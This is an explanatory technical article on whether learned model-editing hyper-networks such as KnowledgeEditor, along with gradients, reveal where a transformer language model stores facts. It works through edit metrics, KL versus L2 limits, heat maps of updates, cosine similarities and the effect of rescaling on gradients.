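# Using learned edits and gradients to find where a language model stores knowledge

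## What it can mean to say that a parameter stores a fact

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Given "Paris is in", a capable model puts most of the probability on "France". It learned this association during training, which adjusted billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicted its training text well. The model has no entry for "Paris" to look up, so anyone who wants to correct an outdated fact, delete a private one or explain an answer has to work out which parameters are responsible. Researchers call this search localisation.

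One way to look for where a model stores a fact is to change its parameters and see how its answers change. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a second neural network to produce parameter changes that alter one answer and leave the rest the same. They suggested that this network could also serve as a "probe", since its changes show which components have to be altered to manipulate a fact. Whether such a probe also finds the parameters that store the fact depends on what "store" means, and people use the word for at least five different claims.

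### The parts of a transformer

The transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce as the standard architecture for large language models, is a stack of layers. Each token enters at the bottom as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector on its way up. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer ℓ is

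h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where Attn is the layer's attention module, MLP is its feed-forward network (short for multi-layer perceptron), and h′ is the stream once attention has added its part. Unroll this from the bottom and the final vector is a plain sum: the token's starting vector plus the contribution of every component below. The model converts that vector into a score for each possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. So one can ask how much each component adds to the score of "France". A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the sum, but for a fixed input it mostly reweights the contributions.

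Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention module has several heads working in parallel, each with four matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K produce vectors whose match determines how much weight the current position gives to each earlier one. The value matrix W_V determines what information the head takes from those positions, and the output matrix W_O writes the result into the stream. Changing W_Q or W_K therefore changes which positions the head draws from, while changing W_V or W_O changes the information it adds to the stream.

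The MLP works on one position at a time and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function and the b terms are constants. Each entry of the vector σ(W₁h + b₁) is a neuron. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) explains that the output is a sum of the columns of W₂, each weighted by one neuron's activation, which is why many researchers treat the columns as memories. The model computes activations anew for each input, while its parameters stay the same.

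### Loss, gradient and fine-tuning

Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the correct token is "France", the loss is about 0.05 when the model gives it a probability of 0.95, and about 2.1 when the probability is 0.12. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with more text.

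Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, is the crudest way to change a fact stored in a model. De Cao and colleagues used it as a baseline, taking gradient steps towards the new answer until the model's output flipped or they reached 100 steps.

### Hyper-networks and model editing

A hyper-network is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, or a change to them. Ha, Dai and Le (2016) named the idea in *HyperNetworks*. In one of their experiments, a hyper-network with 4,240 parameters generated the 12,544 weights in one layer of a small digit-reading network. That network scored 99.24%, compared with 99.28% for a version trained in the ordinary way.

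For language models, a hyper-network usually outputs an update, ΔW, that is added to an existing weight matrix W. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the loss is backpropagated through both the language model and the generated update, but training adjusts only the hyper-network. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a document into an update for a 284-billion-parameter model in a single pass. The updated model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents, compared with 63.4% without the update. This shows that the update adds information from the document to the weights, but it doesn't show where ordinary training on the same document would have stored that information.

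Model editing means changing a trained model's weights so that a chosen answer changes and other answers do not. Editors usually work on three-part facts, such as (Paris, is located in, France), and a typical test edit replaces "France" with something false, say "Italy". Researchers then score the result on three measures.

- Edit success: does "Paris is in" now yield "Italy"? Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compute it as the gain in the probability of "Italy" divided by the largest gain possible. A rise from 0.05 to 0.88 scores 0.87.
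- Retention: do other answers stay as they were? "Marseille is in" should still yield "France".
- Paraphrase accuracy: does "Paris is situated in" now yield "Italy" too?

An editor can do well on two of these and badly on the other. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned only the first layer of a fact-checking model, every edit succeeded and 99.4% of other answers stayed the same, but the answers to only 42% of the rewordings changed along with the original. When they fine-tuned all the layers, the figure for rewordings rose to 96%, but only 87% of other answers stayed the same. Even a good score may overstate how well an editor works. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which success on the edited prompt declined once the test used natural questions and free-form answers.

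That paper uses "locality" to mean that unrelated answers stay the same, while *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) uses it to mean that an edit stays within a small subset of parameters. An edit can have either property without the other, and none of the three measures above describes where in the model the edit took place.

### Five claims and their tests

Suppose someone says that a region of a model, meaning any chosen subset of its parameters, stores the fact that Paris is in France.

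People who say that a parameter stores a fact may mean that *training wrote the fact there*. This is a claim about the model's history. A clean way to check it is to freeze every parameter outside a chosen region, train the model on a new fact, and record which parameters could change (a ground-truth mask). Chang and colleagues did this with 156 sentences defining things that rose to prominence in 2021, using models whose training text was older. For each sentence, they trained only a random sample of MLP columns until the model had nearly memorized it. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the same principle to personal information. No such record exists for a fact that a model learned in ordinary training, when every parameter could change.

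Or they may mean that *removing this region removes the fact*. The test is to set the region's contribution to zero and ask the model the question again. Keeping the model's other knowledge intact matters as much here as in editing, because deleting half the model would also remove the fact about Paris. So Chang and colleagues count a removal as clean only if the model can still reproduce the other texts it had memorised.

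A more demanding claim is that *copying this region into another model carries it over*. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call the operation grafting. Take a pre-trained model θ_pre and a fine-tuned version θ_ft, and let γ be a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. The grafted model is

γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

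where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If the grafted model can do what the fine-tuned one does, the region was enough. Their skills were tasks such as judging sentiment, but one result matters for facts too. The parameters that had moved furthest in fine-tuning made a worse graft than an equally small region chosen by optimisation, so the places that training changed most were not the best places to copy from. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, apply the method to newly learned facts about films, and also graft everything except the suspected parts, to see whether the model can manage without them.

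Another claim is that *changing this region changes the answer*. To test it, one confines an edit to the region and scores the edit on the three measures. To learn whether the result is particular to that region, one also needs a random control, which repeats the same edit in randomly chosen regions of equal size.

The last claim, that *activations passing through here carry the information*, concerns a single run of the model. The experimenter garbles the word "Paris" so that the model no longer answers "France", pastes in one activation from a clean run, and measures how far the answer recovers. Causal tracing is the best-known test of this kind. Nief and colleagues point out that the pasted activation overwrites everything computed upstream of it, so such tests cannot show whether a component supplied the information or merely passed it along.

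### How the claims come apart

A toy model illustrates the differences. It has two components, A and B, that can add to the scores of two possible answers, "France" and "Italy". After training, A adds 3 to the score of "France" and B adds nothing to either score. An editor then changes B so that it adds 5 to the score of "Italy".

| Intervention | Score of "France" | Score of "Italy" | Probability of "France" |
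|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Remove A | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Remove B | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Edit B | 3 | 5 | 12% |
| Edit B, then remove B | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Edit A to add its 3 to "Italy" instead | 0 | 3 | 5% |

The edit to B succeeds, while A still adds its 3 to "France". B was a place to edit, but it didn't store the original fact. Removing B from the original model would not remove the fact, and copying the original B into a model that lacks the fact would not add it. After the edit, B does store the new association with Italy, but this doesn't show that B stored the original fact before the edit.

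Editing A also works, so we can't distinguish the two components by whether an edit succeeds. The gradient doesn't distinguish them in this example either, because for the target "Italy", the loss initially falls by 0.95 per unit of score added, whichever component adds it.

Small additions to the toy model show how the remaining claims can differ. Suppose training had also left a third component that adds 3 to "France". Training would still have written the fact in A, but removing A would leave the probability of "France" at 95%. Or suppose that A acts at the word "Paris" and an attention head copies the result to the end of the sentence. Activations passing through that head carry the information, and removing the head destroys the answer, but the head stores nothing about Paris, since it would copy Rome's country in the same way.

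In a real transformer, later layers take the output of earlier ones as input, so an edit to B could disturb everything above it. Hase and colleagues nonetheless propose this kind of overriding as a hypothesis for why edits succeed in layers where causal tracing suggests the fact is not stored: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The table's fifth row also has a counterpart in real models. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites a result by Holmov and colleagues, who masked under 10% of the edited weights and reversed over 70% of edits that they had not used to find the mask. The edits were made with ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite MLP matrices by formula. If the old answers come back that easily, much of what produced them was probably still in the model.

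### What an editing hyper-network can support

An editing hyper-network can directly support only one of the five claims, that changing this region changes the answer. But a hyper-network typically spreads its update over many matrices at once, and the success of the whole update does not show that the part in any one matrix would have been enough. Testing that requires applying the part alone. De Cao and colleagues describe their probe as revealing which components "need to be changed", which is a stronger claim because it implies that no other change would have worked. In the toy model, an editor that had learned to use B would make B look necessary, although A would also have worked.

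Concluding from a successful edit that training wrote the fact in the edited component assumes that the hyper-network learned to edit the component that already supplied the answer. Its training objective doesn't require this. The objective rewards changing the answer while leaving neighbours undisturbed, and editing B can do both as long as B's input distinguishes Paris from Marseille. Training the hyper-network to leave Marseille unchanged should therefore steer edits towards components that can distinguish the two cities, which need not be the components that supply the country.

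## How the KnowledgeEditor hyper-network computes an edit

The idea of using a hyper-network's changes as a probe began with KnowledgeEditor, which De Cao and colleagues trained. An edit starts with a question, the model's current answer and the desired answer. A backward pass through the language model gives the gradient for the desired answer, and the hyper-network turns that gradient into a change for each weight matrix. Adding these changes to the matrices completes the edit.

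### From a question to an update

The hyper-network takes the three pieces of text as one sequence. It runs an LSTM (long short-term memory network, which processes text token by token and keeps a running summary) over the sequence forwards and backwards, and a small network condenses the result into a single vector, h.

For each weight matrix W, further small networks turn h into five outputs. Two vectors, α and β, have one entry for each row of W. Two more, γ and δ, have one entry for each column. The fifth output, η, is a single number. The update is then

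ΔW = σ(η) (α̂ ⊙ ∇L + β̂), with α̂ = softmax(α)γᵀ and β̂ = softmax(β)δᵀ

∇L is the gradient of the loss on the new answer with respect to W, so it has the same shape as W. The matrix α̂ is an outer product whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of softmax(α) multiplied by the j-th entry of γ. Multiplying the gradient by α̂ entry by entry strengthens it in some places and weakens it in others. The bias term β̂ has the same form and adds a change that doesn't depend on the gradient. The gate σ(η) scales the whole sum, where σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−η)), which lies between 0 and 1.

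Ordinary training subtracts a multiple of the gradient, but this formula adds the update. The scales in α̂ therefore have to be negative wherever the edit should follow the direction of ordinary training. The softmax makes every row factor positive, so γ determines the sign of each scale.

The outer products keep the hyper-network to a manageable size. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but the five outputs for it contain only 3,073 numbers. This makes the editor less precise. It can emphasise a row or a column of the gradient, but it can't scale each entry independently, because the scales in one row are always a fixed multiple of the scales in another.

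The LSTM takes only text as input, so the hyper-network sets its scales and gates without access to the gradient they will multiply. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin et al., 2021) criticises this choice because the gradient is a rich source of information about which parameters affect the answer. MEND, the editor introduced in that paper, takes the gradient as its input. KnowledgeEditor still relies heavily on the gradient through the formula. When De Cao and colleagues tried a version without the gradient, it learned far too slowly.

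### A worked example

Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has a gradient with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let α be (2.2, 0), which the softmax turns into (0.9, 0.1), and let both entries of γ be −1. The scales are then −0.9 across the first row and −0.1 across the second. Let the bias term be zero, and let η be 0, so the gate is 0.5.

| | First diagonal entry | Second diagonal entry | Ratio |
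|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 2:1 |
| After the row scales | −1.8 | −0.1 | 18:1 |
| After the gate (ΔW) | −0.9 | −0.05 | 18:1 |

A plain gradient step would change the first entry twice as much as the second, while KnowledgeEditor changes it eighteen times as much. The off-diagonal entries stay at zero because scaling a zero gradient leaves it at zero, and only the bias term could have changed them. The pattern in an update therefore depends on both the gradient and how the hyper-network has learned to transform it.

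For this one question, the 18:1 update is slightly worse than the plain gradient. To a first approximation, it lowers the loss by 1.85 (2 × 0.9 plus 1 × 0.05), while a gradient step of the same length would lower it by about 2.0. The update would be preferable only because of its effect on other questions. If the second entry also affects what the model answers about Marseille, then leaving it nearly unchanged is worth the slightly smaller reduction in loss.

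If η is −6 instead and everything else stays the same, the gate falls to about 0.0025 and the two entries change by −0.0045 and −0.0002. The ratio is still 18:1, but the matrix is practically unchanged. BERT base, one of the two models in the experiments, has twelve layers, each with four attention matrices and two MLP matrices. With one gate per matrix, the hyper-network has 72 gates, so it can spread an edit across the model or put nearly all of it in a few matrices.

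### Training the hyper-network

Training adjusts only the hyper-network, which has to solve this problem:

minimise Σ L(θ′; x̂, a) over the questions x̂ in P, subject to C(θ, θ′) ≤ m

Here θ stands for the model's original parameters and θ′ for the edited ones. P contains the question and, in one version of the editor, paraphrases of it. The new answer is a. C measures how much the edit has changed the model, and the margin m is the largest change allowed.

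For C, De Cao and colleagues used the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the model's predictions before and after the edit, on a sample of other questions. For one such question it is

KL = Σ p(c) log [p(c) / p′(c)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers c, p is the original model's probability for each and p′ the edited model's. Suppose that the original model gives "France" a probability of 0.95 for Marseille and leaves 0.05 for "Italy". If an edit about Paris lowers the 0.95 to 0.90, the divergence is 0.017. If the edit lowers it to 0.12, the divergence is 1.8. The measure therefore registers small shifts in probability well before the answer itself changes, which retention does not.

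A hard limit is awkward for gradient training, so De Cao and colleagues replaced it with a price, a technique called Lagrangian relaxation. The hyper-network minimises

L + λ(C − m)

and a second process adjusts λ, which can't go below zero. When the edits break the limit, λ rises and disturbance to other answers becomes more expensive. When they stay within it, λ falls and training concentrates on making the edits succeed. It isn't clear that the moving price is essential. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, rebuilt KnowledgeEditor with their own objective, gave its terms fixed and equal weights, and still kept 98% of other answers unchanged on fact-checking.

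The margin also shrinks during training. An update of zero satisfies any margin, so a tight one at the start could keep the hyper-network's updates close to zero. De Cao and colleagues began with a loose margin and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of edits were succeeding. Ten such reductions leave about a tenth of the original margin. By then the hyper-network can already change answers and has to learn to do so with less disturbance.

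KnowledgeEditor was trained in two versions, each about half the size of the model it edited. One, with 54 million parameters, edited BERT base, a 110-million-parameter model fine-tuned to judge whether claims are true or false. The claims came from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, with entries such as "Tardigrades are also known as space bears." The other, with 67 million parameters, edited BART base, a 139-million-parameter model that writes out answers to questions from zsRE, such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" The paraphrases came from machine translation into another language and back.

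For a true-or-false claim, the new answer is the opposite label. For zsRE, De Cao and colleagues took new answers from the model's own list of likely alternatives, which makes the task easier. Hase and colleagues' editor succeeded on 97.4% of edits towards such an alternative, compared with 94.5% of edits towards the correct answer.

### Why a limit on distance between parameters failed

Computing the KL divergence means running the edited model on other questions at every training step. Limiting how far the parameters move would take less computation, and De Cao and colleagues trained a version of KnowledgeEditor that limits the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared changes to all the parameters) instead of the KL divergence. On fact-checking, 99% of this version's edits succeeded, but only 45.10% of other answers stayed the same, compared with 98.14% under the KL limit.

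Distance treats all parameters alike, but the model's answers depend much more on some than on others. Suppose the score of "France" for Marseille changes by 10 for each unit of one parameter and by 0.1 for each unit of another. Moving the first parameter by 0.1 shifts the score by 1, while moving the second by 5 shifts it by only 0.5. A limit on distance would permit the first move and might well forbid the second, even though the first does twice the damage.

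A hyper-network makes this worse, because it can learn to produce short updates with large effects. The L2 version's objective did not include other questions, so training did not discourage changes to parameters on which many answers depend. On a true-or-false task, a particularly easy way to succeed is to push every claim towards the new label. Such an update would change the target answer and its paraphrases, and preserve only the answers that already had that label. The scores fit this explanation, as the L2 version had 45% retention but the highest paraphrase accuracy of any method in the comparison, at 99%.

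A result from Hase and colleagues shows that the L2 limit had little effect. When they trained their version of the editor on FEVER with no limit of any kind, retention fell from 98.27% to 40.42%. They used a slightly different model (RoBERTa base instead of BERT base), so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but 45% retention with an L2 limit is about what one would expect without any limit.

The distance limit came from Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), and it worked in their paper, *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*. They wanted to fine-tune a model on changed facts while limiting the rise in loss on all the others. Enforcing that directly took a lot of computation, so they limited how far the parameters could move instead, because a small enough change in the parameters can't change the loss much. When they fine-tuned the last layer of BERT base on 32 changed facts without this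 limit, accuracy on the remaining facts dropped from 50.5% to 1.1%. With a limit on how far any single parameter could move, it dropped only to 43.4%, and accuracy on the changed facts was only about five points lower than without the limit.

Two differences probably explain why the same idea failed for KnowledgeEditor. Zhu and colleagues chose the size of their limit by checking accuracy on both the changed and the unchanged facts, so the limit indirectly depended on the model's behaviour. They also used ordinary gradient descent, which doesn't learn across edits how to make the most of a fixed distance.

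*Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) had already argued that distance between parameters is useful only as far as it tracks change in the function from inputs to outputs, and had proposed penalising that change directly. Later editing methods have looked for a compromise between constraining the parameters and constraining the function. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses the curvature of the loss to find directions in parameter space that locally have little effect on the model's existing capabilities, and restricts edits to those directions. A large parameter change is therefore acceptable if it follows them.

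A KL limit doesn't guarantee a good edit. When Mitchell and colleagues added a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, edit success (averaged over the original input and its variants) dropped from 0.80 to 0.36. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, KnowledgeEditor trains on many edits in advance, so it can learn what kinds of change make an edit succeed while staying within the KL limit.

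### How well the edits worked

The previous section gave the trade-off that fine-tuning runs into on fact-checking. KnowledgeEditor largely escaped it, as De Cao and colleagues' scores show (all in per cent):

| Method | Fact-checking: edit success | Retention | Paraphrase accuracy | Question answering: edit success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100 | 99.4 | 42.2 | 98.7 | 91.4 |
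| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100 | 87.0 | 95.6 | 100 | 67.6 |
| KnowledgeEditor, L2 limit | 99.1 | 45.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 46.7 |
| KnowledgeEditor, KL limit | 98.8 | 98.1 | 82.7 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| KnowledgeEditor, KL limit and paraphrases | 98.5 | 98.6 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 98.6 |

Even when trained without paraphrases, the editor carried 83% of its fact-checking edits over to new wordings, about twice the figure for fine-tuning the first layer. With paraphrases, it generalised as well as fine-tuning all layers and left far more of the other answers unchanged. It was weaker at question answering, where about one edit in twenty failed, but applying it repeatedly until the answer changed raised success to about 99%.

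KnowledgeEditor's advantage over fine-tuning looks smaller when the fine-tuning is carefully tuned. Hase and colleagues chose the optimiser, step size and number of steps separately for each dataset before comparing fine-tuning with KnowledgeEditor on single edits. On FEVER, both methods changed practically every target, and fine-tuning preserved slightly more of the other answers (98.80% against 98.28%). On zsRE, fine-tuning with simple gradient descent succeeded on 99.4% of edits, with 75% retention, while KnowledgeEditor succeeded on 84.7%, with 72% retention.

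Much of the damage suggested by those low retention figures was one wrong answer replacing another. The underlying BART model answered only 21% of zsRE questions correctly, so most of the answers an edit could change were already wrong. Hase and colleagues found that an edit by their improved version of the editor left about 96% of correct answers unchanged, compared with about 75% of incorrect ones.

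Successive edits were a more serious problem. After ten edits in a row on zsRE, a version of the editor trained only on single edits had a success rate of 0.1%, compared with 83% for gradient descent. The hyper-network had learned its scales and gates for one set of weights, and every edit moves the model away from that set. Training on sequences of ten edits raised the success rate to 88%. *ManiEdit* (2026) still lists continual editing as a weakness of hyper-networks that stay frozen after training. When the editor is used as a probe, its updates are therefore informative, at best, about the model it trained on.

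KnowledgeEditor also failed on larger models. Mitchell and colleagues confirmed its performance on the original BERT and BART models, with edit success of 0.95 and 0.98. On four models with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, edit success was between 0.00 and 0.04.

### What the editor was free to change

When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned only the first layer, the changes could occur only there, so their location cannot be used to learn anything about the model. KnowledgeEditor could change nearly every weight matrix, which makes it appealing to use its updates as a probe for where the model stores knowledge. Its objective does not reward keeping an update small or confining it to a few matrices. De Cao and colleagues nevertheless report that the updates tend to concentrate on a small subset of components, so the concentration must come from the language model, the gradient or the design of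 the hyper-network.

KnowledgeEditor's success alone doesn't show where a model stores knowledge. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests, it could change only the MLP matrices in the last three layers of BERT, or in the last two layers of each half of BART, and the scores of 0.95 and 0.98 come from those restricted versions. An editor can succeed in a region someone else picked without that region being special. Where the editor makes its changes might show that a region is special, but only if it can choose between regions.

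The choice wasn't entirely neutral, though, because the gradient enters every update, so matrices with large gradients start with an advantage. The softmax also makes the row factors in each matrix add up to 1, so the average factor is 1/768 in a matrix with 768 rows and 1/3,072 in one with 3,072. The hyper-network can compensate through γ, but differences in update size between matrices of different shapes may still partly reflect this scaling.

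KnowledgeEditor could not change the biases (the constants that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix), the layer normalisation parameters or the embeddings (the starting vectors for the tokens). The first two groups are small, but the embeddings make up about 23 million of BERT base's 110 million parameters. If the embedding for "Paris" stored some of the model's information about Paris, KnowledgeEditor would have had to change the answer by editing other parameters, and a map of its updates would show only those.

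## What KnowledgeEditor's updates showed, and the argument from updates to storage

After training KnowledgeEditor, De Cao and colleagues looked at which matrices it changed most. They averaged its updates over many edits and compared the result with the raw gradient and with the changes that fine-tuning makes. The three patterns had little in common.

### Where the changes fell

De Cao and colleagues made this comparison on BART base, the question-answering model. Six encoder layers read the question, and six decoder layers write the answer. Each encoder layer has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices. Each decoder layer has the same six, plus four more attention matrices that bring in information from the encoder. That makes 96 matrices, with about 99 million entries in total. For each method, De Cao and colleagues drew a heat map with one cell per matrix, coloured by the average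 size of the change.

The raw gradient was largest in the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer. De Cao and colleagues think this is why the first layer was the best to fine-tune.

Fine-tuning changed all layers almost evenly, even though it follows the gradient, because the optimiser, RMSProp, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. At the first step, the average contains only the current gradient, so the division leaves only the sign. A parameter with a gradient of 2 and one with a gradient of 0.002 then move equally far. Most edits needed only one step, so there were no later steps in which the differences could reappear. One plain gradient step on the same model, towards the same answers, would have changed each parameter in proportion to its gradient.

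KnowledgeEditor made large changes to only a few matrices, mainly the query and key matrices of self-attention (attention between positions in the same text). De Cao and colleagues found this surprising, because these matrices determine which positions an attention head draws from, while the value matrices determine what information it takes. They also noted that the updates were concentrated in the bottom layer, and contrasted this with a claim that image classifiers memorise in their top layers. The heat map of the updates looked much the same whether or not they had trained the editor with paraphrases.

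Each cell is an average over many questions. If the editor had used different matrices for different facts, the average would have been spread out, so it must have used roughly the same few for a player's team, a country's capital and the other facts in zsRE. The average can't distinguish between two explanations for this pattern: the editor may have a general-purpose way of changing answers, or the model may keep all its facts in different rows and columns of the same few matrices.

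### How similar the updates were

De Cao and colleagues also compared the directions of the updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

| Pair | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Gradient and fine-tuning | 0.451 |
| Gradient and KnowledgeEditor | −0.018 |
| Gradient and KnowledgeEditor with paraphrases | −0.025 |
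| Fine-tuning and KnowledgeEditor | −0.010 |
| Fine-tuning and KnowledgeEditor with paraphrases | −0.011 |
| KnowledgeEditor with and without paraphrases | 0.183 |

The 0.451 is about what RMSProp would be expected to give. If the gradient's entries followed a bell curve, the cosine between the gradient and the vector of its signs would be about 0.80. A gradient with a few very large entries gives a lower cosine.

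The cosine similarity between the editor's updates and the gradient is close to zero, although the editor's formula multiplies the gradient. A version with no gradient input took about ten times as long to reach the same accuracy on fact-checking. On question answering, it never exceeded 75% edit success and 50% retention. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the editor may turn the gradient towards a direction that preserves other knowledge, or that there may be so many parameters that cosines fall to zero whatever the real similarity.

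The number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. The cosine between two independent random directions in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. For 99 million entries that is about 0.0001, so a cosine of −0.018 is about 180 times larger in magnitude than expected by chance. Averaging over many edits should bring a chance result even closer to zero.

But these updates are far from random directions in 99 million dimensions. In KnowledgeEditor's formula, the sign of each scale depends only on its column, so the editor can reverse the gradient in a whole column but not in a single entry. Suppose that both the gradient and the update fell mostly in four matrices with 768 columns each, and that the editor set the column signs at random. It would then make only 3,072 independent choices, and the typical cosine would be 1/√3,072, or 0.018. This is only an illustration, since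 much of the gradient lay elsewhere and the signs are not random, but it shows that the size of the cosine is unremarkable given the structure of the updates. Even the averaging argument is weaker, because one trained editor may use similar signs from one edit to the next.

The minus sign is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning moves in the direction that lowers the loss and has a positive cosine with the gradient, so a negative value should mean that the editor moved slightly in the direction that raises it. But a successful edit has to lower the loss. Either De Cao and colleagues recorded the two kinds of update with opposite signs, or the edits were large enough to have effects that the gradient at the starting point doesn't predict.

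If a cosine of 0.018 is typical of single edits, nearly all the movement in the heat map would be perpendicular to the gradient. To a first approximation, only the part of an update that lies along the gradient changes the loss, and at this cosine that part makes up about 0.03% of the update's squared length. The update would have to be about 55 times as long as a plain gradient step to have the same first-order effect. Some of the perpendicular movement may protect other answers, and some may do nothing. The map shows how far each matrix moved, but doesn't separate the movement that changed the answer from the rest.

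The two versions of the editor had similar heat maps, but their updates had a cosine of only 0.183. This is possible because a heat map reduces 99 million changes to 96 sizes, and two updates can match in all 96 and still be perpendicular. A cosine of 0.183 is far above chance, but either update accounts for only about 3% of the other's squared length. So changing the editor's training data had little effect on which matrices it changed most, but altered most of what it did inside them. There seem to be many ways to change the same answers through the same matrices.

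### From updates to storage

In their introduction, De Cao and colleagues connect the probe to the mechanisms that cause the model's answers. Elsewhere they are more cautious. They call the analysis "very limited", write that the size of the updates "may unfold" how models encode facts, and leave a proper investigation to future work.

They never argue in full that the matrices their editor changed are where the facts are stored. The closest they come is a remark about earlier research on minimal changes to neural networks, where the components that need updating "can be interpreted as controlling or encoding" a behaviour. To get from the heat map to a conclusion about storage, one needs four premises:

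1. The editor was free to change any matrix.
2. It learned to change only a few.
3. It changed those few because they control the fact.
4. What controls a fact stores it.

The premise that KnowledgeEditor was free to change any weight is nearly true, but the exceptions matter more for BART than for BERT. The word embeddings, which it could not change, make up about 39 million of BART's 139 million parameters. The first encoder layer is the earliest place where the editor could alter how the model processes a name. If the best edit would have changed the name's embedding, a change to the first layer may have been the nearest substitute. Some of the concentration of updates in the bottom layer could therefore come from excluding the embeddings.

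The claim that the editor changed only a few matrices depends on measuring change by size. The failure of De Cao and colleagues' L2 limit had already shown the weakness of that measure. The heat map applies the same measure to each matrix, so a small change that was essential to the edit may appear paler than a large change that had little effect.

### What the editor's design contributes

Part of the pattern may come from the editor rather than BART. The softmax in the update formula tends to give larger updates to matrices with fewer rows, which could help explain why one of the two MLP matrices in each layer changed little. The softmax can't explain why queries and keys changed more than values, because all three matrices are 768 by 768 and go through the same formula.

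The gates make it easy to concentrate an update in a few matrices, but the hyper-network has no comparable way to select single weights scattered across the model. Even if a fact depended on a few thousand such weights, the editor would still have to work with whole matrices, rows and columns. The gates therefore help to explain why the updates were concentrated in a few matrices, but not why they were concentrated in those particular ones.

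The objective doesn't reward sparse updates, but De Cao and colleagues trained the hyper-network with weight decay, a common setting that pulls a network's own weights towards zero. Those weights produce the vectors γ and δ, which multiply the two terms of the update, so the update shrinks as the weights do. If changing a matrix contributes little to successful edits, its update would slowly shrink towards zero. The effect is probably modest, but it favours updates concentrated in fewer matrices.

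The gradient may account for some of the editor's preference between layers, since it was largest in the first encoder layer and the editor also favoured the bottom of the model. But the gradient was also large in the last decoder layer, which the editor's map did not emphasise, so the editor did not simply copy the gradient. De Cao and colleagues stress this difference, and it's the best evidence that the editor learned something beyond what its input already contained.

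None of these features distinguishes queries and keys from values, so the preference must come from the gradients these matrices receive or from their role inside BART. Either way, the preference reflects a property of the language model, but not necessarily where it stores facts.

### The same function with different gradients

A more basic problem with using gradient sizes to judge importance is that two models can give identical answers to every question and still have different gradients. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its output is a × b. If the output is 4, the target is 5, and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for a is (4 − 5) × b and the gradient for b is (4 − 5) × a.

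| | a = 1, b = 4 | a = 4, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient for a | −4 | −1 |
| Gradient for b | −1 | −4 |
| Gradient × weight, for a | −4 | −4 |
| Gradient × weight, for b | −4 | −4 |
| Change to a alone that gives 5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Change to b alone that gives 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The larger gradient belongs to a in the first model and to b in the second. The two models compute the same thing, so this difference can't reflect where either one stores its answer. The parameter with the larger gradient needs the smaller edit, so the edit sizes also swap between the models. A map of gradients and a map of updates could therefore point to different parameters in the same model, and both would change if someone rewrote the model without altering its behaviour.

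A transformer allows the same trade. An attention head uses its query and key matrices only through their product, so one can double the first and halve the second without changing any answer. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proved that such rescaling can put the heads of a standard attention layer in any order of gradient size, provided their gradients aren't zero. Kim also rescaled the heads of trained classifiers, confirmed that the predictions stayed the same, and ranked the heads again. In a typical test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients stayed in the top three. In the most extreme case, removing 22 heads from a sentiment classifier left an accuracy of 94.84% when Kim chose them by one ranking and 50.92%, close to guessing, when Kim chose them by the other. When Kim instead ranked heads by how much removing each one changed the output, the top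 three were the same before and after rescaling in all 66 tests.

Value and output matrices can also trade scale in this way. The two MLP matrices can do so exactly if the function between them is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, but not if it is GELU, the smoother function that BERT and BART use. These cases come from a companion paper, *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026), which also shows that optimisers like RMSProp don't remove the problem. Suppose one model has a = 1 and b = 1, and another has a = 4 and b = 0.25, so both output ab = 1. If RMSProp raises every parameter by 0.1, the first model outputs 1.21 and the second about 1.44. The even map from fine-tuning would look the same for both models, although the edits change their outputs by different amounts.

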